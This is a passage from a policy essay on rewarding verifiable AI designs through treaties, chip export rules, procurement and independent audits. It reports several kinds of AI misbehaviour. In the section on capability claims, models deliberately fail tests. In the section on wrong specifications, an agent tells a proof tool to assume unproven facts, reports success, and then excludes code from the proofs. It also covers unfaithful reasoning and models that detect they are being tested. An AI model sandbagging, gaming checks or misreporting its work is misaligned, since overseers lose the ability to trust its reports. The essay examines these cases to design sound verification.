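Interviews are weaker evidence, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal people. Visits are more useful, but there are millions of AI chips. Inspectors could therefore examine each data centre thoroughly once and check only samples after that.

Compute is the easiest input to track because its supply is limited. A treaty might require states to declare every training run above $10^{26}$ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, averaging 40% of their top speed, can perform about $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 98% of this work, $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations are left unaccounted for every 90 days. At that rate, a secret run would take about four years to reach the threshold.

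The threshold would have to fall over time, though. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, after four years a run 1/81 the size would produce an equally capable model. The unexplained 2% could complete that run in about 18 days.

A state might also split a banned run into 1,000 small jobs. If inspectors examine a random 1% of all jobs, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes they can recognise a piece of a banned run.

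An opaque model trained in a monitored data centre passes these checks as easily as an interpretable one, so a treaty based on them would reward states for building verifiable data centres and chips.

### Claims about what a model cannot do

A state can show that its model has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that the model lacks one is much harder. If a treaty bans models that can design dangerous viruses, and a model fails all 10,000 of the inspectors' questions on the subject, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognised the test and answered badly on purpose. Under such a treaty, the owner has a motive to train the model to do this.

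Inspectors could get indirect evidence from the training records. A model trained with little compute, on data that excludes virology, is less likely to be dangerous. But a capable model may infer some of what its training data omitted.

Interpretability would help to the extent that it covers the model. In a model like Steerling-8B, inspectors could look for labelled concepts related to viruses, but the dangerous knowledge might be in the unlabelled part.

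A gatekeeper could let a system release a DNA sequence only with a proof that the sequence isn't on a banned list. Inspectors could then check the proof system and the list, without having to determine what knowledge the model contains. But the owner could still run the same model elsewhere without the gatekeeper, so inspectors would also need hardware records showing where the model was running. A treaty that rewarded verifiable architectures would therefore probably need verifiable data centres first.

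Harack and colleagues note that a treaty could set rules for how developers build models, since some methods might count as very safe, and they cite the work of Dalrymple and colleagues on guaranteed safe AI as an example. A treaty could reward such methods by, for instance, letting states deploy systems with approved gatekeepers after a short check of the safety proof, while requiring months of testing for all other systems.

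### Why states refuse useful inspections

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often gain by agreeing to limit them, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Monitoring involves a transparency-security trade-off, because an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same transparency may expose secrets that make a state easier to attack.

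A simplified version shows how it can prevent a deal. Write $d$ for the chance that inspectors catch a violation, $G$ for what a state gains by cheating undetected and $L$ for what it loses if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$(1-d)\,G \leq d\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \geq \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 30$ and $L = 70$, inspectors must catch at least 30% of violations. If the treaty saves each state 10 in military spending but each loses $50d$ from the secrets that inspectors learn, a state will accept inspections only if $50d$ is at most 10, so $d$ cannot exceed 20%. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, and the states keep arming although each would prefer a treaty that both obeyed. If better technology reduced the loss from exposed secrets to $20d$, states would accept any $d$ up to 50%, and a deal would become possible.

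In the basic version of Coe and Vaynman's formal model, only one side can arm, but they show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can.

Harack and colleagues give several examples of how verifying compliance can expose information that states or companies want to protect. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors might have seen biotechnology companies' trade secrets. For AI, a list of every military data centre would help inspectors find undeclared chips, but it would also show an enemy what to bomb.

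Verifiable architectures could make this problem worse or better. Inspectors who look directly at a model may learn more about how its developers achieved their results if the model is interpretable. But a formal proof can establish one property without anyone having to study the rest of the system.

AI is also hard to control by treaty because so much of it is civilian, and states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how this affects arms control in *Dual Use Deception*. Harack and colleagues list the article among works that judged AI verification politically infeasible, and object that these works didn't consider technology that lets inspectors check a computation without seeing the data.

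### Checking a model without seeing it

That technology relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. A commitment reveals nothing about its file, but if someone later substitutes a different file, it won't match the commitment. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. While a state trains or runs a model, its chips or network devices calculate commitments to the code, the data and the weights.
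2. The state gives these commitments to the inspectors.
3. Later, the state sends the actual files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there check that the files match the commitments.
5. The computers apply the inspectors' tests to the files and release only the results.

Sharing only pass-or-fail results could leak very little information. Twenty such results contain at most 20 bits, whereas a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion. But one bit can matter a great deal if it reveals whether a model can find flaws in a submarine's software. The inspected state would want to review the tests for such questions, and seeing them would let it train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest developing methods to show that a secret test measures what its designers claim, though these would never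 be perfect.

The chips in step 1 could use *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip and produces a signed record of the code that ran. Some AI chips already offer this. But the inspected state owns the building and has plenty of time to tamper with the hardware, so the equipment would need inspection at the start and continuous monitoring afterwards.

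The state may also distrust the hardware. When the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans disable them. A Chinese ministry could have the same worry about a security feature in an American chip. Network devices that the two sides had built together might be easier to accept.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* depend less on trusting the hardware. They let a state prove that a model with committed weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. The FairProof scheme for loan decisions keeps weights secret in a similar way. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, so the method currently suits small models and occasional checks better than a frontier training run. It also can't show that the state isn't running a different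 model in another building.

These methods protect a state's secrets but don't make an opaque model any easier to understand, because a test in a neutral data centre still only examines the model's behaviour. If the model had a verifiable design, the same equipment could check a complete formal proof and report only that it was valid. The other side would get strong evidence and learn almost nothing else. A treaty that accepted this result in place of repeated tests and visits would appeal to armies, because it would mean fewer foreigners in their data centres.

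### Design rules in SALT II and START I

Arms control treaties have changed the design of weapons before. In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators had trouble with cruise missiles because nobody could reliably tell a missile's range or warhead from the outside. They partly solved this by counting the aircraft that carried the missiles.

*SALT II* (1979) classed several existing aircraft types as heavy bombers, including the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, along with any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Each heavy bomber counted towards a combined limit on bombers and long-range missile launchers, which would have fallen to 2,250. The agreed figures for November 1978, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, add up to 2,284 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union, so both had a reason to keep aircraft out of the count.

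A state could do this through design. One of the treaty's agreed statements exempted an aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The difference had to relate to what the aircraft could do, so a coat of paint would not have been enough.

The United States also added rounded fairings where the wings met the body on B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell these bombers from other B-52s. The fairings probably cost little compared with the missiles and the rest of the conversion, and they revealed only which aircraft carried cruise missiles.

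The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violations, including the encryption of missile test data. In November 1986 the United States exceeded one of the limits by deploying another B-52 with cruise missiles. The marking had made the bombers easy to count, but it couldn't make either government stay within the limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States waited nearly three years after its first public accusations before exceeding the limit, which fits that pattern.

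The dispute over test data led to a stricter rule. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers, and a rival who intercepts them can learn about its performance. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only where encryption impeded verification, so the two sides could argue about which measurements were needed for verification. START I, signed in 1991, banned telemetry encryption with narrow exceptions and required each side to give the other recordings of its flight tests.

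This rule changed how states tested missiles more than how they built them, and its main drawback was that it gave away information. The two sides broadly complied, despite some disputes, until the treaty expired in 2009. By then Russia was developing more new missiles than the United States, so it had more to reveal. The treaty that followed, New START, required data from at most five launches a year. Verification also took a lot of administration. START I's verification protocol ran to 500 pages, according to Harack and colleagues.

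The bomber rule is the more promising precedent for AI because it exempted weapons whose visible structure limited what they could do. A limit on powerful models could similarly exempt systems that have a gatekeeper. But rebuilding an aircraft takes months and may be visible to satellites, whereas an operator can switch off a software gatekeeper in seconds. The exemption would be safe only if hardware monitoring could detect that the gatekeeper had been switched off.

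A treaty could adapt the telemetry rule to AI by requiring developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable. However, that reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, whereas telemetry had to be accurate because missile engineers relied on it themselves.

### Trade as a reward

A treaty can also reward members through trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and other researchers propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to write international standards into its law and enforce them. Certified countries could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries inputs such as AI chips.

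Similar arrangements exist in aviation, shipping and finance. For example, members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, send experts to evaluate each other's rules. Such reviews are easier for states to accept than foreign inspectors in a data centre, because the national regulator can check the companies and keep their secrets. But the other states have to trust that regulator, and a government that wants to cheat can tell its regulator to ignore violations.

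The reward would matter a lot to a small country that depends on exports, but less to the United States or China, whose trading partners would lose a great deal by cutting them off. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods were made with AI once most companies use it. Above all, the certificate would reward verifiable models only if the international standards required them. A country whose law required only process audits could be certified while its companies sold opaque models, as they can under most domestic rules adopted so far.

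### Chips in exchange for verification

Chips are a more direct reward because developers need them and a few companies control their supply. A government could allow exports of better chips, or approve them faster, if the chips had features that let it check where they were or what they were doing.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three companies that develop location technology, told congressional leaders in a 2026 letter that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the letter in June, citing NBC. The companies would profit from the technology, so their letter is weak evidence that approvals would be faster.

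The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would require verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, to detect illegal diversion. One permitted mechanism is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a buyer who knew the date could prepare.

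Another mechanism uses a signal from the chip to check its location. In a common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable, which rules out Beijing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them. This comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing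 in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology.

The bill has a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century.

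The other two measures would make it harder to offer China chips in return for inspections. The Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rules, so a president who wanted to trade chips for access to Chinese data centres might need congressional support.

China may not want the reward. The most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence is the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while trying to build their own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. He compares the new bills with a law he voted for in 1998,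 which put strict export controls on American satellites. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts.

The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that verification features would have the same effect as a ban. Bessent also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips may still be valuable, but it will become less valuable each year that China catches up. A location signal also provides no information about the model on the chip, so at present the reward would go to trackable hardware.

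### The American-Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking compliance would be very difficult, because a missile looks the same from outside whether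 an officer or a program ordered the launch. AI in weapons is the area where Harack and colleagues see the least prospect of verification.

A treaty with inspections still looks distant. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In May, ARIA had reached a similar view of the prospects for international consensus on gatekeepers. Such treaties can take a long time, as states spent decades on verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

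The dialogue might still create some demand for inspectable systems. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). These could include ways to check a proof or examine a model's internals, although behavioural tests are easier to agree on and apply to both countries' existing models.

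The incident channel may provide a stronger motive. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same Straits Times article as Chan, asks how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to show that nobody had ordered it to. Tamper-evident records of the agent's instructions would help, even if the model were opaque. But if the instructions were harmless, China would still want to know whether someone had trained the agent to attack such targets. Inspecting the model might reveal this if it were interpretable. A proven limit on which computers the agent could reach might have prevented the intrusion.

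## Preventing systems from passing without being verifiable

Treaty inspectors, purchasing officers and regulators have to judge from evidence whether a system has the property they want to reward. A developer may find it cheaper to produce the evidence than to build a system with the property. An opaque model might pass because somebody proved that it meets the wrong specification, because its explanations merely sound right, because the company certified one model and deployed another, or because the standard has become loose enough for everybody to meet. Auditors should catch these problems, but the companies being audited often choose and pay the auditors.

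### Two pass probabilities

Anyone designing a reward should estimate two numbers. Write $p_v$ for the probability that a truly verifiable system gets the reward and $p_o$ for the probability that an opaque one does. If the reward is worth $R$, choosing the verifiable design raises the developer's expected reward by

$$(p_v - p_o)\,R.$$

The table shows this for a reward of $10 million, with invented probabilities.

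| Situation | $p_v$ | $p_o$ | Gain from being verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine checks a proof of the right property | 95% | 5% | $9 million |
| Inspectors accept any plausible explanation | 95% | 50% | $4.5 million |
| Auditors accept good records | 95% | 90% | $0.5 million |
| The same, but makers of verifiable systems are new and lack records | 60% | 90% | –$3 million |

If the verifiable system costs $3 million more to build, the developer will choose it only in the first two situations. Doubling the reward would raise the gain in the third situation to just $1 million and would double the opaque system's advantage in the fourth.

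A stricter test doesn't always help. If it cuts the pass rate for unverifiable systems ($p_o$) from 50% to 10% but also cuts the rate for verifiable ones ($p_v$) from 95% to 50%, the difference between them shrinks from 45 points to 40. Certifiers therefore need to track both wrongful passes and wrongful failures. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) does this for specifications written by language models, by measuring how often they accept a faulty run of a program and how often they reject a correct one.

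### Proofs of the wrong specification

Suppose a buyer wants a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the specification allows any position where the number appears, a program that returns the position of the last 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 can still have a valid proof that it meets the specification.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write formal specifications for 581 problems from a programming competition site. It checked each specification against right and wrong answers, including tricky cases that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1–57.8%. Models often failed on problems they could write a correct program for. A language model acting as judge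 missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so a certifier shouldn't rely on another model's opinion of a specification.

Most of these errors are probably unintentional. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model trained to write verified programs and found that weak or misaligned specifications were far more common than obvious cheating. But AI agents sometimes weaken a check to pass it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes using agents to write and prove security software at the German company secunet. When one agent couldn't prove certain facts, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. Banning all exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs them.

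The finished collection passed 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations, yet proof alone had missed several defects. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two of the inputs used to calculate encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of those inputs. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independently written program for the same protocol.

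A certifier can reduce the risk by requiring a list of every assumption and every excluded part and by trying the specification on programs known to be wrong. *VerusEval* (2026) includes an automatic check for specifications that require nothing of substance. Someone other than the developer should write the tests, because Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the program and its tests can build the same mistake into each.

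### Explanations that do not match the computation

A bank could use a language model to write a fluent reason for every loan refused by an opaque model. An inspector might accept these reasons even if they had no connection to the opaque model's calculation.

Language models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable. A common test slips a hint into a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with published weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count detected acknowledgements of the hint in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so the text a customer sees may be less honest than the reasoning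 that preceded it.

Other researchers have compared models' explanations with what happens inside them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers found cases where an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. They could see this in the model's internals but not in its text. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning, so an answer can be right even though the explanation is wrong.

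If a rule requires explanations to be, say, 80% faithful but doesn't name the method of measurement, each developer can pick the method that gives the highest score. The score depends heavily on that choice. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A more reliable check is to change the details of an application and see whether the model's prediction changes as its explanation implies. Suppose the bank's notice gives a high card balance as the reason. If the inspector resubmits the application with an average balance, the predicted risk should fall by roughly the amount the explanation implies. If the inspector changes something irrelevant according to the notice, such as the applicant's postcode, the risk should stay the same. The interpretable loan model passes easily because its explanation is the calculation.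 Passing is much harder for an opaque model with a separate explainer, because the inspector picks the cases without warning.

For language models, where there is rarely one fact to change, researchers are trying to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal states as the reasoning develops. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces in those states. Inspectors could use this difference only if the developer gave them access to the model's internals.

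### A certified model and a different one in use

A company could also certify an interpretable model and then serve customers a cheaper opaque one. This need not start as fraud, since a provider may redirect requests to another model simply because the advertised one is busy (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

An inspector who sees only a system's answers will struggle to notice that the provider has replaced the certified model with another. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the output of several models from that of compressed versions of the same models, and it did no better than guessing. A provider may also recognise an inspector's questions and send only those to the certified model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the interface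 that customers see and have no control over the provider's internal logs.

*API-TAIL* (2026) identifies occasional model substitution as the hard case. If a provider uses the wrong model for 2% of requests and the inspector checks 100 answers, there is a 13% chance that none of them came from the substitute. Even if some did, the inspector might not recognise them. The inspector must also allow for the fact that a provider may run the right model with different settings from the inspector's copy. A check that ignores this will reject honest companies and so lower $p_v$.

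Hardware gives stronger evidence. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses confidential computing to run audits on protected hardware. The hardware signs a record linking the model's digital fingerprint to its test results, then publishes it in a log. When a customer later asks a question, the protected hardware loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the log, and it signs each answer. If the certified product includes a gatekeeper, the fingerprint should cover that too.

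The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Running it without protection cost $2.61 on the same processors and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable graphics processors could cost as little as five times the price of unprotected use. That is still expensive for a busy service, but the added cost would be very small for a bank that makes a few thousand loan decisions a day. Customers also have to trust the hardware's maker.

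### Standards that every incumbent meets

An opaque model can pass most easily, and without deception, when the standard stops requiring verifiability. Most vendors met the Orange Book's C2 class without a formal proof, and the final version of SB 813 mainly calls for audits of internal controls.

If every established company passes in the first year without changing its product, the standard may be too weak. The companies' systems may also have been verifiable already, so officials should look at which systems fail. A certifier could keep a set of reference systems that everyone agrees are opaque and test them against each proposed revision of the standard. If they would pass, the revision has removed the incentive to build verifiable systems. Legislators could require the certifier to publish the results of this test. They could also define verifiability in law, so that only the methods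 of checking it can be revised.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Loose standards and careless checks are both more likely if the verifier depends on the developer for work. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), an essay in AI Frontiers, Weil makes this argument against independent verification organizations (IVOs). The proposals he criticizes include the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill introduced in July 2026 that would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs.

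Weil compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped around for good ratings, which put pressure on agencies to be lenient to win their business. AI developers can similarly look for a lenient verifier, so competition among verifiers may lower standards.

Ball's safeguard, revoking the licences of lenient verifiers, does not satisfy Weil, because it takes the very expertise that governments are said to lack.

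Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil gives two reasons why the comparison fails. First, UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest results because they lost money when buildings burned. Second, the people who buy a toaster are usually those it might injure, so they have reason to prefer a well-tested one, whereas a cyberattack by an AI agent may harm a company that never bought anything from the developer.

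Weil would instead have insurers do the verifying, under the compulsory liability cover he also favours. Insurers would have to pay the claims if they underestimated a risk, and would lose customers if they overestimated it. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers would charge more where a risk was hard to judge, which he calls "a tax on opacity and misalignment".

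The insurer has no financial reason to assess losses accurately beyond its policy limit, much as a developer has none beyond what the company is worth. On a $500 million policy, overlooking a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would cost the insurer only $50,000 a year on average. Weil acknowledges this limit and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of extreme risks, and perhaps make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

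The proposal addresses the conflict of interest well, but does less to favour verifiable designs. Insurers want fewer claims, and a developer can achieve that by monitoring an opaque model closely. A verifiable design would get a lower premium only if underwriters could judge its proof and thought it made claims less likely. Mandatory cover might at least give underwriters a reason to learn how to judge such proofs.

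### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The state could withdraw an auditor's certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests many auditors skipped some measurements.

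For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old system for one. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

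Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. For airborne dust, they reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, while repeat measurements found only 19% there and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because industry had persuaded the regulator to set a limit that plants could just meet, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

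The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under the old and new rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

In these results, the chance that a reading over the limit would pass, the equivalent of $p_o$, fell from about 65% to 14%. If auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limit, $p_v$ was 100% throughout. A plant's gain from cleaning up therefore rose from 35% to 86% of the value of a pass.

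Plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

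The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

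### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Each developer could pay a fee into a fund, and officials would pay auditors from it at a rate that covers the real cost of the work. Illinois already forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The main safeguard in Ball's proposal for private governance is much like Gujarat's threat to withdraw certification, which did not prevent widespread false reporting.

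Randomly assigning auditors is harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of those may do other work for its developer. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and AI audits probably need the same.

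Back-checks work only if a second team can repeat the measurement. In Gujarat, both teams used the same methods to sample the same chimneys and drains. An AI inspector can similarly rerun a proof checker, compare fingerprints or change the facts in a loan application. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's safety staff have enough authority, so officials could learn little from a mismatch about whether either auditor did the job properly. That difference is a practical reason to reward verifiable properties over good procedures.

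There are too few frontier developers to check only one in five, so officials should recheck a random sample of the claims in each audit. Suppose an audit covers 200 claims and the auditor has falsified ten. If a second team rechecks 40 claims at random, it has about a 10% chance of missing all ten. The team should make these checks without notice and on the system that customers use. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls only for that day, and some AI models can tell when they are being tested.

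Officials could estimate $p_o$ directly by submitting opaque systems with excellent paperwork as decoys. If 30 independent decoys all fail, the rule of thumb used for the grid gives 95% confidence that $p_o$ is below about 10%. The true $p_o$ is probably higher than the estimate, because a company with $100 million at stake will prepare its application more carefully than officials prepare a decoy. Officials could estimate $p_v$ the same way, using systems known to be verifiable.

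## Calculating whether the reward is large enough

A developer that expects a verifiable system to pass more often than an opaque one still has to compare that advantage with its cost. Keep $p_v$ and $p_o$ for the pass rates of verifiable and opaque systems, count the reward $R$ per year, and write $C$ for the yearly cost of verifiability, including profit lost because the verifiable system lags behind. If an opaque model earns a profit of $M$ before any reward, the verifiable design is the better choice when

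$$M - C + p_v R > M + p_o R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (p_v - p_o)\,R > C.$$

Suppose the reward is worth $3 billion a year, and verifiable systems obtain it 90% of the time and opaque ones 30%. Choosing the verifiable design then raises the expected reward by $1.8 billion a year. If an opaque model costs $1 billion a year to train, a verifiable design that costs twice as much adds $1 billion, which is less than the increase in expected reward. A design that costs 100 times as much adds $99 billion, and the reward would have to be worth $165 billion a year to cover it. With a $3 billion reward, the developer breaks even when the verifiable design costs 2.8 times as much to train as the opaque one.

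$R$ is the profit from the reward, which can be much smaller than the price of a contract. A developer that keeps 20% of a $3 billion contract as profit gains $600 million. The policy also has to last, because the developer pays for training before it collects anything. If there is a 20% chance each year after the first that a new government ends the policy, five years of the $1.8 billion annual advantage are worth about $6.1 billion on average instead of $9 billion.

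### Government spending and company revenue

Government purchasing is the reward whose value is easiest to estimate, because federal contracts are public. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers American federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Between September 2023 and March 2026, agencies committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year. The total could reach $91.8 billion if agencies used the contracts in full.

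These totals are rough because a search for "AI" misses systems that agencies bought under another name and counts contracts in which AI plays a small part. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) gives $5.6 billion for those three fiscal years, far more than Denford and colleagues found for most of the same period. *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026), from the federal government's auditor, GAO, puts all federal contracts at about $793 billion, which is an upper limit on AI contracts for that year.

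When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it published revenue detail like that in audited accounts. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the latest figures from the filing. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figures come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one person for the quarterly figure, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites several people for the November figure.

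| Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI contracts, money committed: $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Contract records |
| Federal AI contracts, potential value: $91.8 billion | Same contracts, if agencies use them in full | Contract records |
| Anthropic's revenue: $17.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Company filing |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue: $81 billion | End of October 2026 | Company filing |
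| OpenAI's revenue: $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue: $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The two companies have counted revenue differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But the gap between their revenue and government spending is too large for the accounting difference to explain. In three months, Anthropic took in more than twice what federal agencies had committed to all AI vendors in two and a half years.

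The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. A preference that was binding only on civilian agencies could therefore influence about $1 billion of that value. This is another reason to doubt purchasing rules like M-26-04, which are optional for national security systems.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how much a frontier developer needs government customers. Early in 2026 the company refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary labelled it a supply chain risk. Denford and colleagues wrote in May that this effectively ended its work for the whole federal government. Its revenue still rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. The company might have grown faster with those contracts, and the dispute had nothing to do with interpretability. But a developer that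 can grow this fast after losing a customer is unlikely to redesign its main product to please that customer.

### What a lag costs

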